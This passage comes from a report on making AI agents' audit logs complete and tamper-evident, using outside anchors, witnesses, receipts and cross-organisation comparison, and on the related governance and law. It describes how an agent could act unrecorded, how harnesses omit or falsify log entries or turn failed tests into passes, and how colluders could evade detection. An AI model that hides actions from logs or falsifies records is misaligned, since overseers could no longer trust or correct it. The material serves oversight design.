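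A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder writes at fixed intervals, such as every minute, even when the agent has done nothing. If the bank sends each heartbeat to an outside service along with the latest record number, it cannot later pass off a log of 40 records as complete when a heartbeat included record number 47. Regular heartbeats also let a verifier tell an idle agent from a broken recorder. But they do not reveal a single refund that bypasses a working recorder.

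#### Actions that nobody recorded

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot show that a self-written log is complete. For example, an agent might send two approved emails and log both, but also send a third, unapproved email and leave it out. The log, signatures and checkpoints would be identical if it had sent only the two approved emails, so an auditor with no other evidence could not tell whether the third was sent.

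The auditor needs a record that the agent does not write. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The gateway's record reveals a discrepancy that needs investigating, but does not explain it.

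Agent software already loses records by accident. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and its tools and usually write the record as well. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It left replies out of the record for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

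#### Estimating the gaps

When several incomplete logs cover the same actions, their overlap can give an estimate of how many actions all of them missed. Suppose the agent's log contains 80 payments, the payment company's contains 90, and 72 appear in both. The payment company recorded 72 of the 80 payments in the agent's log, or 90%. If it also recorded 90% of all payments, the total is

90 ÷ 0.9 = 100

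The two logs together contain 98 different payments, so about two are in neither.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this method, called capture-recapture, on a system whose logging components repeatedly crashed and restarted. The test combined two logs of the agents' activity with a record of the final state of the system they had worked on. The true number of actions fell within the estimated range in 269 of 277 usable runs, but in only 10 without the record of the final state.

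Capture-recapture assumes that the chance of losing a record does not depend on what the record contains. In a simulation where actions invisible in the final state were a fifth more likely to go unrecorded, the estimated range contained the true number only 19% of the time, and nothing in the result indicated a problem. An organisation that chooses which records to hide would break the same assumption. The method is therefore useful for measuring accidental loss, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it to detect fraud.

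Theodoro also tested a simple counter that numbered every action at a gateway. When records went missing independently, it did slightly better than capture-recapture, with a narrower range that was about as reliable. But when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the counter's range almost never contained the true number.

### Comparing records across organisations

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agents under suspicion write the record and that part of the logging system may be helping them. Its design puts recorders outside the agents' control at five points: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder keeps its signing key in protected hardware and numbers the entries on each channel. If entry 43 arrives and entry 42 is missing, an alarm goes off.

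The alarm works only if someone honest controls the recorder. A bank that controls it can leave out the refund without using a number. Sardianos and colleagues concede that no design can prevent this within one organisation. The omission can be detected only when the bank's records conflict with another organisation's, so they require several organisations to take part. Each would continuously publish the root hashes of its log and disclose the contents only under legal process.

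In the refund example, the payment company has a record of the $450 and the agent's signed request. An auditor who compares the payment company's log with the bank's finds the omission.

If the payment company agrees to leave out the refund too, the two logs match, neither has a gap, and witnesses cosign both. HANSARD's method then finds nothing unless the auditor also has a record from someone else, such as the customer's bank. To prevent this, the colluders must recruit every other party that saw the action. Anchoring also helps if the companies start colluding after a complaint, because the refund is already in an anchored log, but not if they agreed beforehand.

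Two colluders can also support each other's lies. Sardianos and colleagues let an investigator hold a named party responsible only if independent recorders in different organisations support the finding. The bank and the payment company could nominally meet that condition while jointly blaming a software vendor, so the auditor has to check both whether the organisations are separate and whether they share an interest.

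The comparison does not help with an action that only one organisation can see, such as an agent reading a customer's file without permission. Sardianos and colleagues propose that, before the system starts, operators publish a signed list of the channels they record and the known ones they do not. An investigator could then tell whether evidence has disappeared or nobody ever arranged to collect it. HANSARD is a proposed architecture that nobody has yet built and tested.

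### The interval between an action and its record

If the bank's control software approves a refund and saves the record in the background, the refund can go ahead while its record exists only in memory, and a crash at that moment erases it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, explains that no queue or cryptographic proof can remove this problem. The software must either wait until the record is safely on disk or risk losing it.

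Beshane built a prototype that returns a signed receipt with each decision, stating whether the record was safely on disk at that point. With four worker threads on one computer, the choice had a large effect on speed:

| | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decision without a record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signed record, possibly still in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
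| Signed record, on disk before the answer | 16 ms | About 242 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower. A delay of 16 milliseconds is small compared with the time a model call takes, but the limit of 242 requests a second could matter. Adding workers didn't raise this limit, because the prototype saves records one at a time. It only increased the median wait, from 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight. Saving several records in one disk operation, or giving separate agents separate logs, could raise the limit.

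Shaw's normal configuration also saves each decision before answering, and refuses to answer if it can't. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the chain. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays. When the system was fully loaded, four organisations with separate chains completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

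Recording first creates the opposite problem, because the log can contain approvals for actions that never ran. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had a decision in the chain but received no answer, and 4,548 answers arrived after the client's deadline. An auditor who finds an approved refund therefore cannot assume the bank paid it.

In *Using SCITT-like transparency services for authority binding in AI decision records*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Christian (2026) recommends recording a hash of the same request before and after sending it. If the hashes differ, someone changed the request after its approval. If the later record is missing, the auditor knows to ask what happened. Christian is the founder of a company that sells a transparency service of this kind.

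A record on the bank's own disk can survive a crash, but the bank can still delete it before the next anchor. In the logs Shaw exported, up to several hundred events at a time had no checkpoint covering them. The outside receipt described earlier for large payments closes this gap too.

### False records

A hash chain can verify even when the records in it are false or incomplete. Dai and colleagues added one to a harness called aider, then made the harness leave a model reply out of the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

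Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records either. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records, a panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered versions and 10% of the originals. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered versions and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered versions, but also flagged 42% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues had much better results with a second account of each run. A separate program logged all traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that the harness started and the files that it changed. They searched for anything that appeared in only one of the two accounts. Using rules fixed beforehand, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a harder test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the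 log of model traffic also contained the false result. The process log still revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

The second account has to come from someone the verifier trusts. If the bank runs both the harness and the logging program, it can falsify both. The company that supplies the AI model may have its own copy of each call that the bank can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of 708 calls, and all matched their own log exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

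#### Receipts from the receiving party

When an action involves another company, that company can sign a record of what it received. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent uses sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a transparency log. For the refund, the payment company's receipt would contain the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response. The bank's agent cannot forge this receipt without the payment company's key. In Figuera's prototype, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and each receipt was 467 bytes.

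The owner must still trust the payment company, which could sign a false receipt as a favour to the bank. Receipts from several services involved in the same transaction make such a deception harder. The owner also relies on the log's operator to return every matching receipt. An operator with 20 matching receipts could return only ten, each with a valid inclusion proof. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services publish in several logs and searching them all.

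An agent that avoids participating services produces no receipts, and in May 2026 Figuera reported zero adoption. Figuera suggests that selected services could issue heartbeat receipts whether or not the agent calls them, so that missing receipts would be suspicious. The agent's operator might block the heartbeat receipts too, and Figuera has not built this mechanism.

#### What hardware attestation adds

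Attestation identifies the software that produced a record, just as it identifies the software running on WhatsApp's AI servers. If the bank's recorder runs in protected hardware that also holds the signing key, the bank's staff cannot sign an invented record themselves or secretly replace the recorder with a version that falsifies records.

The recorder can still receive false information. If another program reports that a manager approved a refund, the recorder signs that report whether or not it is true. The verifier also has to trust the processor's maker and the recorder's code.

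In Zhao's email case, the agent logged that a user had clicked in its chat window to confirm an email, but the separate server that issues permissions had no approval for it. Zhao would instead require an approval on that server, given before the email is sent and naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent could not invent such an approval, though it still would not show whether the person had understood what they were approving.

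### Hashes that give away the answer

Publishing a hash instead of a record can still reveal the record if it is short enough to guess. Suppose the bank publishes the SHA-256 hash of a credit decision, which is always "approved" or "declined". An observer can hash both words and see which result matches. Adding an eight-digit customer number gives only 200 million possible records. At ten million hashes a second, a computer can try them all in 20 seconds.

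The bank can prevent this by adding a secret random value, often called a salt:

published hash = SHA-256(random value, record)

Sixteen random bytes have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 10²⁴ years. To prove the decision to an auditor, the bank hands over the record and its random value. The bank can't switch to a different decision later without breaking the hash function.

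Each record needs its own random value. If the whole log shared one value, an auditor who received it to check a single decision could use it to guess the other decisions.

The precaution matters even if the bank keeps its log private. In the eight-record tree described earlier, the inclusion proof for record 4 contains *c*, the hash of record 3. If record 3 were hashed without a random value, the customer who receives this proof could find out whether the bank had approved the person in record 3.

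The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, similarly states in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that a hash without a random value or secret key is generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain. Encrypting the records is another option. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a system that encrypts records by default and lets the operator disclose individual events.

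### What timing and volume reveal

Random values do not hide when entries appear or how many there are. For example, a bank might send each credit decision to an outside log immediately and add a second entry for human review whenever it refuses a loan. An observer who knows that a customer applied at 2:15 could then tell that the bank refused the loan if two new entries appeared instead of one.

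Labels attached to an entry can be just as revealing. In Figuera's design, the encrypted receipts still carry a visible identifier for the service that signed them and another derived from the agent's access token. Without decrypting anything, an observer could learn that one agent used a debt adviser's service six times in a week. The EDPB warns that such details may be personal data if they help identify someone.

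The bank can reveal less by sending checkpoints on a fixed schedule, each covering many customers. It can also add dummy entries so that the log always grows at the same rate. At 1,000 entries an hour, the log would gain 8.76 million a year, and their hashes would take up about 280 megabytes. This rate has to be high enough for busy periods, since otherwise the bank must delay some records or reveal that it was busy. Each dummy also needs its own random value, so that outsiders can't recognise it but the bank can later prove to an auditor that it was a dummy.

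### Erasing personal data

EU privacy law lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. Organisations must also delete such data once they no longer need it and any legal retention period has ended. A log designed to expose every deletion makes both duties difficult to meet.

The EDPB adopted the final version of its guidelines on blockchains in July 2026. Parts of them do not apply to a blockchain that a single organisation controls for its own use. Other logs that cannot delete entries raise the same problem as blockchains. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) also rejected the argument that a blockchain's permanence overrides the law.

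The practical solution is again to log only hashes and keep each record and its random value in an ordinary database. To erase record 4, the bank deletes the record and its random value, including backups and any copies it has given to others. The hash *d* stays in the tree, so the root doesn't change and the inclusion proofs for the other seven records still work. But nobody can recover record 4 from what remains.

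The EDPB treats even a hash made with a random value as personal data while the means to link it to the person exist. The bank should be able to remove that link by deleting the random value, provided no copy has leaked and the hash function remains secure. Without a random value, deleting the record would achieve little, because anyone could still hash "approved" and "declined" and compare the results with the stored hash.

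Logging encrypted records and later destroying the key is riskier. The EDPB points out that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually fail if the blockchain is kept forever, and the full record would then become readable.

The guidelines are not entirely clear about hashes. One passage recommends keyed hashes, among other methods, when an organisation has to put proof of a record on a blockchain. A later passage advises against putting hashed personal data there, because the data is hard to erase. The EDPB seems more comfortable with "perfectly hiding" commitments, which work much like hashes with random values but reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. The bank can also reduce the risk by keeping the hashes of individual records in its own log and depositing only checkpoints outside. Each checkpoint's root hash covers thousands of records, so it is much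 harder to link to any one customer.

A dishonest bank could use erasure as a pretext for destroying evidence. Banks should therefore log every deletion, with the position of the erased record, the date, the legal reason and the person who approved it, but not the customer's name. An auditor could then see whether a bank had deleted a record before its retention period ended, or just after a complaint.

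Sardianos and colleagues recommend keeping hashes for years even if the organisation deletes the content much sooner. The hashes remain useful when someone else has a copy of the content. If the bank gives each customer the credit decision with its random value, a customer who keeps both can still prove years later what the bank recorded.

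## Who runs the anchor services and witnesses

An outside proof is only as reliable as the organisation that provides it, and a verifier may need that organisation, or its successor, decades later. Certificate transparency has the longest record of choosing and removing such organisations. Google, which develops Chrome, makes most of these decisions.

### How Chrome chooses and removes log operators

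Anyone can run a certificate log, but Chrome ignores a log's promise to record a certificate unless the log is on Google's list. Operators apply for listing through Chrome's public issue tracker. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new applicant asserts that it is organisationally independent of every existing operator, and it must tell Google if that changes.

Google then tests whether the log stays online, follows the technical specification and shows the same append-only history from every point of view. It also asks the operator to accept certificates from a special Google root, so that it can submit test certificates and see how long the log takes to add them. From then on the log is in one of six states, which Google defines in a separate guide:

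| State | Meaning | Do its promises count in Chrome? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Google is still testing the log | No |
| Qualified | The log has passed and is on the list | Yes |
| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that enforces the rules knows the log | Yes |
| Read-only | The log takes no new certificates but still serves readers | Yes |
| Retired | The log broke the rules seriously or its operator closed it | Only older promises inside certificates, alongside one from a log in good standing |
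| Rejected | The log failed its tests, or all its certificates have expired | No |

Google retires a log for serious or sustained violations, even if the operator says they were accidental, because it cannot tell an accident from an attack.

A program called Monologue monitors the logs in near real time. Acer (2025) sums up Google's requirements in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* as 99% availability, 100% correctness and "101% communication". Chrome's security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. The engineer in charge first checks whether the monitoring is at fault, then may contact the operator and discuss the problem on a public mailing list. Before retiring a log, the team works out how many certificates this would affect.

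In October 2025 Google updated Chrome's CT log policy to explain how it judges the severity of an incident and how it is likely to respond. According to *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025), the update also clarified how operators should detect and handle incidents. The changes took effect immediately, but Google said it would enforce them only for later incidents. Operators therefore have a better idea of what to expect, though the policy also allows Google to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason".

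Google's *Chrome Browser Update Feb 2022* (2022) ended the requirement that certificates have a promise from one of Google's own logs to record them, starting with certificates issued on 15 April 2022. Ristić noted that this meant Google's logs were no longer a single point of failure in theory, but that the system needed more operators to make this true in practice.

Google's list also determines which logs Firefox accepts. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) tells log operators to apply to Google, although Mozilla may disqualify logs on its own. In February 2026, the Chrome team confirmed that Mozilla had requested and received permission to use the list. Apple keeps its own list.

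Google does not allow most other software to use its list to reject certificates. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* explains that apps had broken severely when Google made necessary changes. Google has therefore frozen the lists it serves to these apps. For apps that can no longer be updated, it added two fake logs whose private keys anyone can download. Developers can use the keys to keep such an app working, but the app then accepts certificates that nobody has logged. Google also planned outages of up to four hours between July and November 2026 to alert developers it could not reach. Companies that verify AI records could have the same trouble if they copy a list that its owner has not agreed to maintain for them.

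#### Seven or eight operators

Acer ended the talk by thanking eight log operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. Treitz and Künnemann count seven operators that Chrome and Firefox trust and eight that Safari trusts.

Five of the eight operators also run certificate authorities, so they log certificates issued by their competitors and often their own. Cloudflare will be the sixth when it opens the authority described in its *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). That will leave only Geomys and IPng Networks, both small companies, without one.

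### Who could refuse an unanchored AI record

Authorities and log operators follow Google's rules because Chrome can make a certificate useless. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google's Chrome team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will reject certificates from authorities that use a common type of key called P-256. The authorities have just over three months to comply. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, calculates that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on such a key. Google's own authority, which Hurst founded, issued about two-thirds of them, so in this case at least the Chrome team did not exempt its own company.

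No organisation stands between every AI action and its effect the way a browser stands between a website and its visitors. Business partners come closest, but a single payment company that refused requests that lacked a receipt would lose customers to less strict competitors. The card networks solved a similar problem by jointly putting a common data security standard into the contracts under which shops accept cards. A shop that wants to take cards has little choice but to agree.

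Large customers can make anchoring a condition of purchase. A hospital group could require its AI vendor to have its log cosigned and withhold payment if the cosignatures stopped. Smaller customers would probably benefit too, since a vendor that anchors its whole log for one customer has little reason to leave the others out. This pressure works only on suppliers, so it doesn't reach systems that an organization runs for itself, such as a bank's internal fraud detection system.

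Insurers can refuse to sell cover or to pay a claim. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could treat a false statement about anchoring the same way, though it might not discover the problem until after an accident. An insurer that covers the bank's own losses wants reliable records of what happened, but if it covers the bank's liability to customers, clear evidence against the bank could cost it money.

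Regulators can reach systems that no partner or customer sees, and they can fine a company that has already benefited from an unrecorded action. But they act more slowly than a payment company's software, and their powers usually end at the border. They cannot inspect every record, so they would have to rely on samples, complaints and automatic alerts about missing checkpoints.

The most practical combination is probably for partners to check individual transactions and regulators to check internal systems. Insurers and customers could then add pressure through their contracts. Partners and regulators matter more because a company that anchors its records only for an insurance discount may decide that the discount is not worth the effort.

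### What makes an operator independent

Chrome treats two log operators as different if they have separate entries on its list. This prevents one company from counting as both of the operators the rule requires, but it doesn't restrict where the companies are based or whose computers they use. At least half of the eight operators that Acer named are based in the United States, and a certificate with promises from two of those meets the rule.

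AI audit records need a stricter test, because the party under investigation may have years in which to put pressure on its witnesses. Five kinds of shared dependence matter:

| | How witnesses could fail together | What a verifier should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One parent company controls several of them | Who can dismiss the management? |
| Funding | Several get most of their income from the bank they watch | What share of income comes from any one audited company? |
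| Jurisdiction | One court can give orders to several of them | Which countries' courts can reach the operator, its parent and its staff? |
| Hosting | One cloud provider can switch them off or copy their keys | Who has physical or administrative access? |
| Software | One bug or malicious update affects them all | Who writes the code and who can install updates? |

The earlier calculation of quorums can turn this into a limit. Let *g* be the largest number of witnesses that share any one of these dependences, and assume the worst, that all *g* cheat or disappear together. With *n* witnesses and a quorum of *k*, the set prevents a split view if

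2*k* − *n* > *g*

and keeps running if

*k* ≤ *n* − *g*

For a quorum of five out of seven, both conditions give a maximum of two. So no more than two of the seven witnesses should share an owner, a main source of income, a country, a hosting company or a software package, and the set needs at least four of each. This standard is demanding, and stricter than necessary for some failures. For example, an outage at a cloud provider can take witnesses offline but cannot make them sign two histories.

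#### Why 15 devices are not 15 witnesses

Separate custodians hold the 15 ArmoredWitness devices, so a power cut or theft affects one device, and someone who threatens a custodian gains only that custodian's device. But all 15 run TrustFabric's firmware, so *g* is 15 and no quorum can compensate. transparency.dev therefore calls for more independent organisations to run witness networks.

A verifier can still use the devices by treating the whole network as a single witness, which counts as signing when at least 10 of the 15 devices sign. The network would then fill one of the seven places in a five-of-seven quorum, and other organisations would have to fill the other six.

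### Six kinds of operator

#### AI companies

AI companies could run the anchor services and witnesses, since they have the engineers and computers, and each would like to catch its rivals cheating. Certificate authorities are a working precedent because they have logged one another's certificates for years.

But AI companies also have interests in common. If several had suffered the same kind of embarrassing incident, they could agree to cosign one another's rewritten logs. There are only a few leading companies, so a small conspiracy would be enough. Under the limit above, AI companies could together safely hold two of seven places.

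#### An industry consortium

A consortium can share costs and keep any one member from controlling the keys. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, belongs to an industry foundation and divides its root keys among five people from different organisations. Three of the five must sign any change to the list of keys that users trust. These key holders do not run the service's log from day to day, so a consortium that copied the arrangement would still need witnesses for the log.

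Members that fund the service may be reluctant to punish one another. They may also be slow to admit a new competitor, which could get them into trouble with competition authorities.

#### A non-profit

A non-profit has no shareholders and can serve small companies for free. Let's Encrypt has shown that this works on a large scale, and now serves 750 million websites, according to its announcement in Newsroom America. The main risk is funding, as Let's Encrypt found with its expensive old logs. Donors may also include the companies that the non-profit is supposed to watch. Public funding, like the German Sovereign Tech Agency's contract with Let's Encrypt, reduces dependence on donors but usually lasts only a few years.

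#### A commercial infrastructure or audit firm

An infrastructure company already has staff on call at night and can accept liability in a contract. Cloudflare, for example, already keeps the log of software for WhatsApp's private AI service. But a commercial firm might also host a customer's website, issue its certificates and sell it AI services, and would risk all that income by reporting that customer's misconduct.

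Audit firms have experience with confidential records and professional rules on conflicts of interest. But a firm that ran a company's anchor service and later audited the company's logs would be checking its own work, so it should do only one of the two.

#### A government institute

A government institute is unlikely to go bankrupt, and a regulator in the same country can easily rely on its signature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a service technically similar to an anchor, a public "randomness beacon" that issues a signed random number every minute and links each one to the last with a hash.

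The state also investigates companies and runs its own AI systems. A foreign company may reasonably fear that an institute will pass information to prosecutors, and a government's institute should not be the only witness to that government's AI records. Elections and budget disputes can also change what an institute does.

#### An international body

Countries that would never rely on each other's institutes might accept an international body. Timekeeping offers a good model. Laboratories around the world keep their own clocks and send the readings to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, which computes the common time from them and publishes each laboratory's deviation every month. A body for AI records could similarly check national witnesses against one another without running any of the logs.

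The closest precedent for jointly held keys is the ceremony that protects the root key of the domain name system, the internet's address book. It takes place about four times a year, normally with at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site. The volunteers come from different countries and bring physical keys to open safe boxes, whose contents activate the signing equipment. Anyone can watch online. But ICANN, which runs the system, is a Californian non-profit and both ceremony sites are in the United States, so the system is still subject to American courts even though the volunteers are international. An organisation created by treaty might not be, but it would take years to set up, and a company harmed by its mistakes might be unable to sue it.

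Because these operators have different weaknesses, a mixed group is safer than seven operators of the best kind. Two AI companies, two infrastructure firms, a consortium, a non-profit and a government institute would together meet the limit on ownership, but they would still have to meet the limits on countries, hosting and software separately.

### The terms of the arrangement

#### Who pays

DeBlasio writes that certificate logs have lacked capacity for years because there are few incentives to run one. Witnesses are cheaper because they store no records, but they still need staff on call to deal with failures. Suppose a properly staffed witness costs $100,000 a year. Seven would cost $700,000, or $3,500 for each of 200 member companies. A flat fee is easy to collect but hard on small firms. A fee based on the number of records would be fairer in one sense, but would reward companies for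 recording less. A fee based on turnover avoids both problems.

#### How to expel a member

Google can act within days because it answers to nobody else on the list, and certificates still work after a log is lost. A group of equals needs written grounds for acting against a member and a vote that excludes that member. But if a witness has cosigned two conflicting checkpoints, that proves it failed, so the group can suspend it at once and hear its explanation afterwards. Verifiers should also require another signature from a member in good standing, as Chrome does, because an expelled witness can still backdate its own.

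If the group expels a company for rewriting part of its log, the witnesses stop cosigning the log and no longer watch it when it most needs watching. It would be better to keep cosigning and publish a notice that the company broke the rules.

#### What happens after a bankruptcy

DigiNotar, a certificate authority hacked in 2011, went bankrupt about three weeks after the fraudulent certificates became public. The Dutch government had already taken over its systems because government websites depended on them. An AI anchor service might not be important enough for a government to take over.

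Audit records need a log's contents to survive after the log closes, and the rules for certificate logs do little to ensure this. Once Google retires a log, the operator no longer has to keep it running, and Google encourages the operator to shut it down and securely delete the key. Deleting the key is sensible because anyone who bought it from a bankrupt company could sign false records with old dates. *Operator-published CT Log Metadata* proposes that operators publish a retired log's final size and root hash. Other organisations that keep these values could then check any later copy of the log against them.

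An anchor service should therefore keep full copies with at least one other organisation from the start and set aside money for storage. Keeping copies costs very little for witnesses. A witness that cosigned a checkpoint for each of 4,000 logs every 400 seconds would sign about 315 million checkpoints a year. At 300 bytes each, these would take up about 95 gigabytes, or about 860 gigabytes with the larger quantum-resistant signatures.

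Verifiers of AI records need to know who ran each witness and when, because two witnesses that were independent in 2026 may belong to one company in 2030 after a takeover. Google Chrome can keep this kind of history for logs. It can record a log's previous operators and the date each one left, and it attributes each promise to the company that ran the log when the promise was made.

#### What a court can order

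The risk from a court order depends on what data the operator holds. A witness can hand over only log sizes, hashes and times, whereas an evidence custodian with full records can hand over a record of everything the bank's agents did. Keeping the servers abroad may not help, because a 2018 US law requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever it is stored. If the bank encrypts the records and keeps the key, the custodian can disclose much less.

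Governments can compel even a neutral body to act, as they did with SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks exchange payment messages. SWIFT is a Belgian company owned by its members, but it had a data centre in the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment data from it, and the public learned of this only in 2006. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Similar sanctions could force a witness to stop serving a foreign company, and the company's log would then go unwatched unless enough witnesses elsewhere remained.

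A court might also order a witness to sign a false history, although that would be far more unusual. A quorum gives good protection against this. If no country has more than two of the seven witnesses, no single country's courts can produce a split view or stop the log.

### When the audited company pays its custodian

In the simplest arrangement, a company chooses and pays the evidence custodian that stores its agents' records. This gives the custodian a reason to favor the company. The custodian might accept records after the deadline, overlook a gap in the sequence or warn the company before an auditor arrives.

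Financial auditing has the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, and it emerged that its auditors had approved misleading accounts and shredded documents.

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some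 of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Since the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much the change in payment alone mattered.

A federation could use the same method for AI records. Companies would pay into a common fund, which would assign each a custodian for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The custodian would report gaps directly to verifiers, and unannounced test records would show whether it handled records properly. Each move to a new custodian costs money and increases the chance of losing records, so the terms should not be too short.

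Payment is a smaller problem for witnesses than for custodians. A custodian that quietly tolerates a missing record may leave no evidence, but a witness makes no judgement about the records, and if it signs two conflicting histories, it leaves evidence that anyone can check.

### How Chrome is choosing cosigners

Google is deciding who may cosign Merkle Tree Certificates, a new kind of website certificate with built-in proof of logging. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) sets out the stages. Google first ran an experiment with Cloudflare in which an ordinary certificate backed up each new one. In the first quarter of 2027, it plans to invite established log operators to start issuing publicly trusted certificates. Other authorities could join from the third quarter.

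Only operators with a usable log in Chrome before 1 February 2026 qualify for the early invitation. Google chose them because they had already shown that they could run a reliable global service. It announced the condition on 27 February, too late for other operators to meet it. The rule gives existing operators a head start of about six months.

The test programme is more open. Clements invited any organisation that already runs a certificate authority or log accepted by Chrome. Each participant must also run a mirror, which publicly copies and cosigns other operators' logs, and make it available to every authority in the test. Google expects at least 99% uptime over 30 days, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime, and wants most of a mirror's checkpoints to be no more than a few minutes behind. Google's only response to failures during the test is to notify the operators.

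In *First External Operators Apply to Chrome’s Post-Quantum Certificate Test Program*, Ivezic (2026) reports that the first outside applications to become public came from TrustAsia on 24 July and Geomys on 31 July. TrustAsia is based in Shanghai. A mirror in China and an authority in the United States would be unlikely to both give in to pressure from the same government, though some American companies may dislike relying on a Chinese operator. Chrome's published plans do not require the authority and the mirror to be in different countries. Ivezic welcomes the wider participation but points out that Google still decides whom to admit.

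Google also wants to change how it supervises the authorities. They now undergo annual audits by outside firms, which they generally hire themselves. Google proposes continuous monitoring that anyone can verify, and says this could replace the audits. New applicants could first prove themselves by running mirrors. Replacing the audits would largely remove the conflict of interest that comes from authorities paying their own auditors, but the monitoring relies on public records. Outsiders could monitor an AI company's checkpoints in the same way, but someone with access would still have to examine the underlying records.

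The duty to run a mirror would be easier to copy. A federation of 20 banks could require each member to run one witness for the others, so each bank would have 19 to choose from. Because the banks share interests, their verifiers should choose at most two of seven witnesses from the federation.

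## What the law requires and what an outside anchor adds

From December 2027, European Union law will require companies to keep logs of what many AI systems do, but it will not require anyone outside the company to hold those logs or to check that the company hasn't tampered with them. An outside anchor is mainly useful when a company has to prove something in court, and European and American courts treat such proofs differently.

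### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its logging duties to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, can also be high-risk. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

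| Article | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | Six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | Six months |

Many of the agents described so far probably fall outside these rules, because neither annex covers an agent merely because it buys office chairs or pays refunds. But the bank's mortgage chatbot could count as high-risk if it assessed customers' creditworthiness.

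The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help identify risks and substantial changes to an AI system, track its performance after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. It prescribes exact contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

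Six months is a short time to keep evidence. If an employer's hiring system rejects an applicant in January 2028 and the applicant complains in September, the employer may already have deleted the log. But the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue that hiring records need to be kept longer. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents they already have to keep under financial services law.

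None of the three articles requires tamper evidence or an independent holder. The words "under their control" also mean that a hospital using a high-risk system may have no logs to keep if the provider stores them all. In a dispute, the provider would then hold the only copy, and regulators who demanded the logs would receive that same copy. The Act's cybersecurity rules cover attacks by unauthorised outsiders, not a company editing its own records.

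Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), goes a little further in a non-binding guide. It advises companies to protect logs against unwanted changes, record who opens them and use redundant servers. It also suggests that someone outside the system's development and administration could be in charge of capturing the records. That person could still work for the same company.

Investment firms already face a stricter rule. An EU regulation from 2017 requires them to keep records that show every correction and that nobody can alter in any other way. The rule covers trades that an AI agent places for clients, whether or not the agent is high-risk. But firms can hold the records themselves.

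### When the duties begin

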